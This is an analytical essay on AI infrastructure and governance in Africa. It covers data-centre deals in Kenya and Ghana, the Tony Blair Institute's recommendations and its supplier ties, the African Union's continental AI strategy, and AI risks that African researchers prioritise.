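Kenya's experience shows how a large data centre can strain a national grid. In 2024, Microsoft and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion data centre there that would run on geothermal energy. The institute praised the plan in its 2024 study and cited it again in April 2025 as a model for public-private partnerships. By June 2026, the project had not gone ahead.

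One of the institute's advisers, Sandy Okoth, who also works for Kenya's investment agency, explained why to an audience in Kenya. According to allAfrica, he said the site would have begun at 100 megawatts and grown to 1,000, consuming "more than half the country's power". His own figures imply a smaller share. Kenya generates about 3,000 megawatts and uses about 2,400 at its peak, so the full site would have needed a third of the supply, equal to 42% of peak demand. Okoth said the main obstacle was that G42 wanted the government to guarantee the expansion, which would have left taxpayers liable for a private investment.

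Some engineers favour building smaller data centres next to power stations to avoid a long wait for new transmission lines. Uganda plans one such 100-megawatt site at its Karuma hydropower station. In *The grid inside the grid*, Awonusi (2026) warns that such projects could become private islands of reliable power in countries where the public supply is poor. He notes that even South African data centres with their own solar farms rely on public lines to carry the electricity. In Cape Town, community groups have challenged plans for two Equinix data centres that could need up to 160 megawatts, arguing that the company had disclosed too little about the centres' power and water use.

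Awonusi thinks governments can accept data centres, but he wants them to publish the terms of each deal and require companies to add new power generation, invest in the shared grid and give local users access to the computers. These are sensible conditions for any company that asks for public land, power or guarantees. They would make some projects too expensive for investors, and governments should be willing to lose those projects.

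### Control and the cost of waiting

The objection to renting is that it sends money and control abroad. An African company that rents from Amazon pays in foreign currency and must accept Amazon's terms. The Tony Blair Institute notes that governments also worry about the US CLOUD Act, which applies to American cloud companies even when their servers are in another country. It attributes some countries' reluctance to work with these companies to "narratives of digital colonialism", a fear close to the algorithmic colonisation Boakye describes. But the institute's own evidence gives the fear some basis. It found that ten cloud companies accounted for more than half of global spending on AI servers in 2024, and it told developing countries to weigh the benefits of giving up some autonomy in return for growth.

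Building locally reduces this dependence but does not end it. A Microsoft data centre in Nairobi would still be subject to American law. Cassava has an African founder, the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, but it buys its chips from Nvidia and is seeking money from investors in the United States and the Middle East. A government that wants control therefore has to ask where the data centre is, who owns it, who can read the data and who can cut off the supply.

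The institute replied in its 2023 column that African countries would lose talent and stifle innovation if they lacked computing in the meantime. This is convincing for most research. GalsenAI, a Senegalese group, used computing power donated by a start-up to build a model that speaks Wolof. A team that trains such a model on rented chips pays the supplier once and can keep the model, without waiting for a national data centre. The argument is weaker for a ministry that wants to put its tax or health records on a foreign cloud, because moving them later may be difficult and the risk lasts as long as the contract.

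Manouan and colleagues recommend renting for immediate needs, building small sites that can expand over the next one to three years, and eventually sharing facilities between countries. They deliberately leave control, data security and the difficulty of changing suppliers out of their cost comparison. The comparison supports renting as the cheaper choice for small teams, but it doesn't show whether a state should accept the dependence that renting brings.

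### The institute's ties to suppliers

Larry Ellison, who co-founded the cloud supplier Oracle, has funded the Tony Blair Institute. Oracle had an employee on the expert committee that advised on each of the two compute studies, as did Microsoft and Nvidia in 2024. The institute's 2023 study said that countries with the strongest relationships with large technology companies would be best placed to provide computing, advice that suits those companies.

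The recommendations do not single out Oracle, however, and several would reduce the power of the big cloud companies. The institute criticises the lack of competition among them and suggests that governments consider building public facilities and supporting local firms. Bias is more likely to affect how much computing the institute tells governments to buy than where it tells them to put it. Oracle and Microsoft earn money when African states rent capacity, and Nvidia does when they build it, but none of the three gains much if a ministry decides that a small model on an ordinary laptop is enough.

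## National strategies, the African Union and Africa's say in global AI rules

A May 2024 column in African Business, whose author is unconfirmed, argues that heads of state should decide how their countries use AI. It says isolated successes will not spread across health, farming and education without an "all-of-government" policy run from the centre. Leaders would first assess their country's infrastructure, skills and computing. They would then settle the "build or buy" dilemma of whether to develop AI at home or use a partner's technology now and gradually build their own capacity. The column doesn't say how to choose, but it warns that companies may want AI faster than officials can understand it, and that governments may respond by overregulating.

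In its April 2025 paper, the Tony Blair Institute proposed a National AI Council, chaired from the centre of government, that would bring together senior officials from ministries and regulators. The institute reasons that power in many African states is concentrated in the head of government, so major reforms need that person's backing. The council would oversee the national AI strategy, write ethical guidelines and give citizens a way to complain about AI systems. A task force within it would keep the country's laws and systems compatible with African Union (AU) standards.

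This is realistic about how such governments work, but it gives the council two conflicting jobs. A citizen harmed by a state AI system would have to complain to the body that promoted it, so an independent regulator would be a better judge of such complaints.

The institute counted fewer than ten African countries with formal AI strategies or policies in April 2025. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, counted about 13 that July: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Tunisia and Zambia. Their count includes drafts, which may explain the difference, but still covers less than a quarter of the AU's 55 members. Binding AI laws are rarer. Nigeria and Kenya had AI bills before their parliaments. Okolo and Raji found that the Nigerian bill on the use of AI, unlike the European Union's AI Act, did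 not sort systems by risk.

### Ghana's funded plan

Ghana launched a ten-year AI strategy on 24 April 2026. Its eight pillars, listed by Citi Newsroom (2026), include education, youth employment, data governance and public-sector reform. President John Mahama announced $250 million for a national AI computing centre and $20 million to start carrying out the strategy, according to the Information Services Department's *Gov’t to Invest $250 Million in World-Class AI Computing Centre*.

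The plan also sets targets that outsiders can check. MyJoyOnline's *How September's Pan-African AI Summit amplifies Ghana's AI ambitions* (2026) lists a National AI Fund of 5 billion cedis over five years, AI lessons in basic schools before the end of 2026, and one trillion tokens of text in Ghanaian languages by 2030. Tokens are the word fragments that language models learn from. The strategy puts current 4G penetration at 41% in rural areas and 88% in towns.

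By late November, Ghana's government had made more progress on planning than on building. In July it promised a delivery framework with yearly milestones. B&FT's *Nat’l AI Delivery Framework in the offing* (2026) presented the framework as an answer to doubts about whether the national AI strategy would be carried out. In October the communications minister, Sam George, said that the state was still buying equipment and that the first phase of the AI data centre would take two years, according to *Phase I of Ghana’s AI data centre to be completed* (2026). He announced on 2 November that work had begun.

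Ten days later, the finance minister proposed spending $300 million over 2027 and 2028 on a National AI Centre and better rural mobile networks. According to *2027 Budget* (2026), the centre would offer shared computing, secure data storage, laboratories and training. If the centre costs the $250 million announced in April, only $50 million will remain for the rural networks.

The centre could also be larger than Ghana needs. At Cassava's cost of roughly $60,000 per chip, $250 million would buy about 4,000 GPUs. That is about five times the number needed to meet the demand for training AI models that the United Nations coalition found across Africa. Ghana would need many other users to keep them in use.

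George argues for the centre on security grounds. According to *Sam George outlines $270m AI investment in Ghana* (2026), he said that analysts in ministers' offices were putting classified material into ChatGPT and Claude, and he questioned whether Ghana's data-residency law was working. The danger is real, but new computers will not remove it unless staff have a local model good enough to replace the foreign ones. Enforcing a clear rule in those offices would be quicker and far cheaper.

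Ghana's most striking result so far involves Publican AI, a tool it adopted before the launch. The Ghana Revenue Authority began using it at Tema port in February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (2026). The software compares the declared value of imports with international trade data and flags suspicious declarations before the goods clear customs. Within weeks, customs revenue rose from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis, but this before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from changes in trade, tax or the exchange rate.

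Ghana's planned oversight is better designed than the institute's council, at least on paper. In Modern Ghana's *Ghana targets AI leadership in Africa*, Jerry John Kponyo, a professor at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, said that Ghana planned to create an independent Responsible AI Authority within the first year, separate from an AI office in the ministry. That gives the government until April 2027.

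### A roadmap for the whole continent

In September 2023, the Tony Blair Institute argued that national plans were not enough, because African countries were working separately with scattered money, talent and equipment. Morocco, for example, had the continent's most powerful supercomputer but did not share it. The institute asked the African Union (AU) to build a pan-African strategy around six considerations. In July 2024, the AU's Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy, which Okolo and Raji summarise.

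| Subject | The institute's roadmap, 2023 | The Continental AI Strategy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Share more data while protecting privacy | Treats weak data protection as a risk |
| Infrastructure | Broadband, data centres and a joint supercomputing project | Stronger technological infrastructure |
| Education | Train data scientists and engineers | AI literacy, skills and research |
| Capital | Public-private partnerships and tax incentives | Collaboration between government and industry |
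| Collaboration | Work with global AI leaders and join their forums | Regional and international cooperation |
| Regulation | Rules on bias, transparency and accountability | Four classes of risk, with responses at several levels |

The two plans cover many of the same topics, but no source shows that the AU took anything from the institute. The AU had set up a working group on AI in 2019, following a proposal by Egypt, and the institute acknowledged in 2023 that a continental strategy was already on the way. Dozens of experts from across Africa informed the final text. Skills, infrastructure and regulation would also appear in almost any plan of this kind. The plans overlap least on capital, since none of the AU strategy's five main areas is devoted to finance.

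The AU's strategy covers harm in much more detail than the institute's roadmap. The environmental risks it lists include electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that threaten water supplies. It treats unemployment and gender inequality as structural risks, and bias as a risk of the systems themselves. It classes misinformation, threats to democracy and the loss of indigenous knowledge as risks to African values. The roadmap supports "community engagement and inclusivity" but does not discuss most of these risks.

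The strategy does not bind the AU's members, so each government can ignore it. In its roadmap, the institute suggested using negotiations over the African Continental Free Trade Area to align national data-protection rules. A trade agreement binds the states that ratify it, so this approach could achieve more than another strategy, though probably slowly.

### Seats in existing forums

The institute advises African states to seek global influence by joining existing bodies and summits. It gives the example of Senegal, which it helped join the Global Partnership on AI. It called the partnership an excellent forum and hoped more African countries would join. It expected the United Kingdom's AI safety summit of November 2023 to produce new international organisations, and urged African states to develop a foreign policy for technology so that they would have a place in these. By 2025 it also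 wanted African governments to use international negotiations to challenge restrictions on advanced chips and AI.

Membership let Senegal take part in discussions about responsible AI, but the institute does not name any decision that Senegal changed. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, describe the partnership as a growing hub for research and technical collaboration, with 44 member states. It is a good place for Senegal to find partners, but membership gives the country little influence over the companies and governments that build the most powerful systems.

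The British summit led to new AI safety institutes, but no African country had one when Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. The paper lists institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada. These institutes study the dangers of advanced models, and several now call themselves security institutes.

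Africans are better represented at the United Nations. Tombe and Kilungu report that eight of the 40 members of its new scientific panel on AI are African. That is a fifth of the seats, close to Africa's share of the world's population. The panel assesses evidence and does not make rules, so its African members can influence governments' knowledge of AI more directly than their policies.

### What Kigali and India produced

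The Global AI Summit on Africa, which Rwanda hosted in April 2025, gave African leaders a forum where they could set the agenda. More than 1,000 people attended, according to The New Times' *Africa must not be left behind, Kagame tells AI summit*. President Paul Kagame told them that Africa had to "adopt, cooperate, and compete". The summit's joint declaration proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. The proposal is ambitious, but the fund will need contributions before it can pay for chips or training.

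The institute wanted the summit to mark a move "from frameworks to execution", as it wrote in African Business that week. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa* made a narrower recommendation, urging countries to reserve advanced AI for their most serious problems, such as food security, disease outbreaks and the high cost of moving goods. Unlike a general call for speed, that advice would help a minister turn down a weak project.

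The most concrete gain for Africa at India's AI summit in February 2026 was the African Compute Initiative, which will share GPUs and cloud platforms with researchers across African universities. Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town announced it at a roundtable on safe AI, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). The initiative is a modest form of the regional sharing that the institute recommends, and it can go ahead before governments agree on a joint data centre.

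The roundtable mainly produced advice for governments. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said that most African states had neither comprehensive AI policies nor the technical staff to carry them out, and that some officials think "AI is ChatGPT". He suggested that governments make safety tests and audits a condition of their contracts, since AI companies want African customers. He also recommended keeping more than one supplier. Panellists wanted offline alternatives for people who can't use digital services.

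### The case for bargaining together

Many African researchers doubt that a seat in a forum led by others brings much power. Okolo and Raji argue that the United States and the European Union lead in writing the rules, while a few large companies set standards in practice through the products they sell. They also describe the "Brussels effect", by which EU regulations spread to countries that had no part in drafting them. A law designed for Europe may require inspectors and courts that a poorer state does not have. On this view, African delegates who join the discussion late can amend the wording of the rules but seldom their priorities.

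Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye, a researcher at University College Dublin, reaches a similar conclusion in allAfrica's *AI Policies in Africa*. He finds that Ghana and Rwanda both endorse ethical AI but struggle to hold multinational companies to it. He wants African countries to bargain collectively through the AU, so that a company refusing one government's terms risks losing access to many markets.

These governments want different things. In Kwarkye's comparison, which covers Ghana's earlier strategy for 2023–2033, Rwanda takes a "defensive" stance towards foreign technology powers and ties control of data to national security, while Ghana is "accommodative" and uses AI to attract foreign investment. Ghana's new strategy has not ended the rivalry. *Ghana Launches National AI Strategy to Drive Digital Transformation and Economic Growth* (2026), from Ghana's Ministry of Communication, repeats the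 ambition to become Africa's AI hub. Every country that wants to be the hub has a reason to offer companies easier terms than its neighbours, and Thigo pleaded at the Indian summit for countries to "stop competing."

The institute's position is closer to its critics' than its advice on forums suggests. It wanted a common African strategy in 2023, and in a 2025 column it said that Africa must define its own approach to AI governance or adopt someone else's. The main disagreement is that the institute expects African states to gain influence by taking part in forums, while Kwarkye expects them to gain it by acting together. His account better explains why Senegal's membership changed so little, since a single small market has nothing to withhold. But collective bargaining is so far only a proposal. Governments could test it without a new treaty by agreeing on the safety conditions that Thigo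 wants in contracts.

### Risks that African researchers put first

A common African position would also need to cover risks that get less attention in richer countries. Segun and colleagues group these risks under the three headings of the *International AI Safety Report*: malicious use, malfunction and harm to society as a whole.

Their examples of malicious use include altered audio clips that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election and Ghanaian fraudsters who use deepfakes to pose as relatives and steal mobile money. They also warn of sexual deepfakes of women, propaganda by armed groups and the use of facial recognition by governments that do not tolerate opposition. A malfunction can be as simple as a power cut that stops a diagnostic tool while a doctor is using it. The wider harms include lost jobs, dependence on foreign suppliers and environmental damage.

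Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI's safety, accuracy or reliability. They propose an African AI safety institute, a yearly AU forum on safety, public education, stronger protection for the people most at risk, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. The language tests look especially useful because safeguards that block a dangerous request in English may fail in Hausa.

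Poor records of AI harms in Africa make it harder for governments to regulate them. Okolo told the roundtable in India that existing databases of AI incidents miss most of what happens in Africa, and that a search for "Africa" brings up entries about African Americans. She also described automated grading systems that had put students at African universities at a disadvantage.

The institute's papers cover some of these risks, including biased and unrepresentative data, privacy, weak cyber security and dependence on foreign models. The 2025 column also warns that AI without oversight could "erode democratic processes". But neither the 2023 roadmap nor the recommendations in the April 2025 paper address election deepfakes, the abuse of women online or autonomous weapons. On the environment, the 2025 recommendations cover only energy-efficient and renewable-powered computing.

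The most serious omission is misuse by the state, because the institute's plan would give the state more data and put the head of government in charge. Tombe and Kilungu describe the 2024 protests by young Kenyans against a tax bill. Protesters built a chatbot that explained the bill clause by clause. Networks of accounts with AI-generated profile pictures promoted pro-government slogans, a campaign Tombe and Kilungu attribute to the state, and the government ordered an internet shutdown. A complaints procedure run from the president's office would have done little for the people detained or missing since then. Kenya's human-rights commission has recorded 82 detentions since June 2024, and 29 people were still missing in early 2025.

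For that reason, Tombe and Kilungu think global rules are necessary but not enough, and want every country to have its own body to oversee AI. They make an exception for weapons, which no state can control alone. Ethiopia and Mali have used Turkish drones against rebels, and both sides in Sudan's war use drones against each other and against civilians. Most of these drones still need a human operator. Tombe and Kilungu want the AU to join the United Nations talks on weapons that choose their own targets. The UN Secretary-General has called for a treaty on such weapons by the end of 2026.
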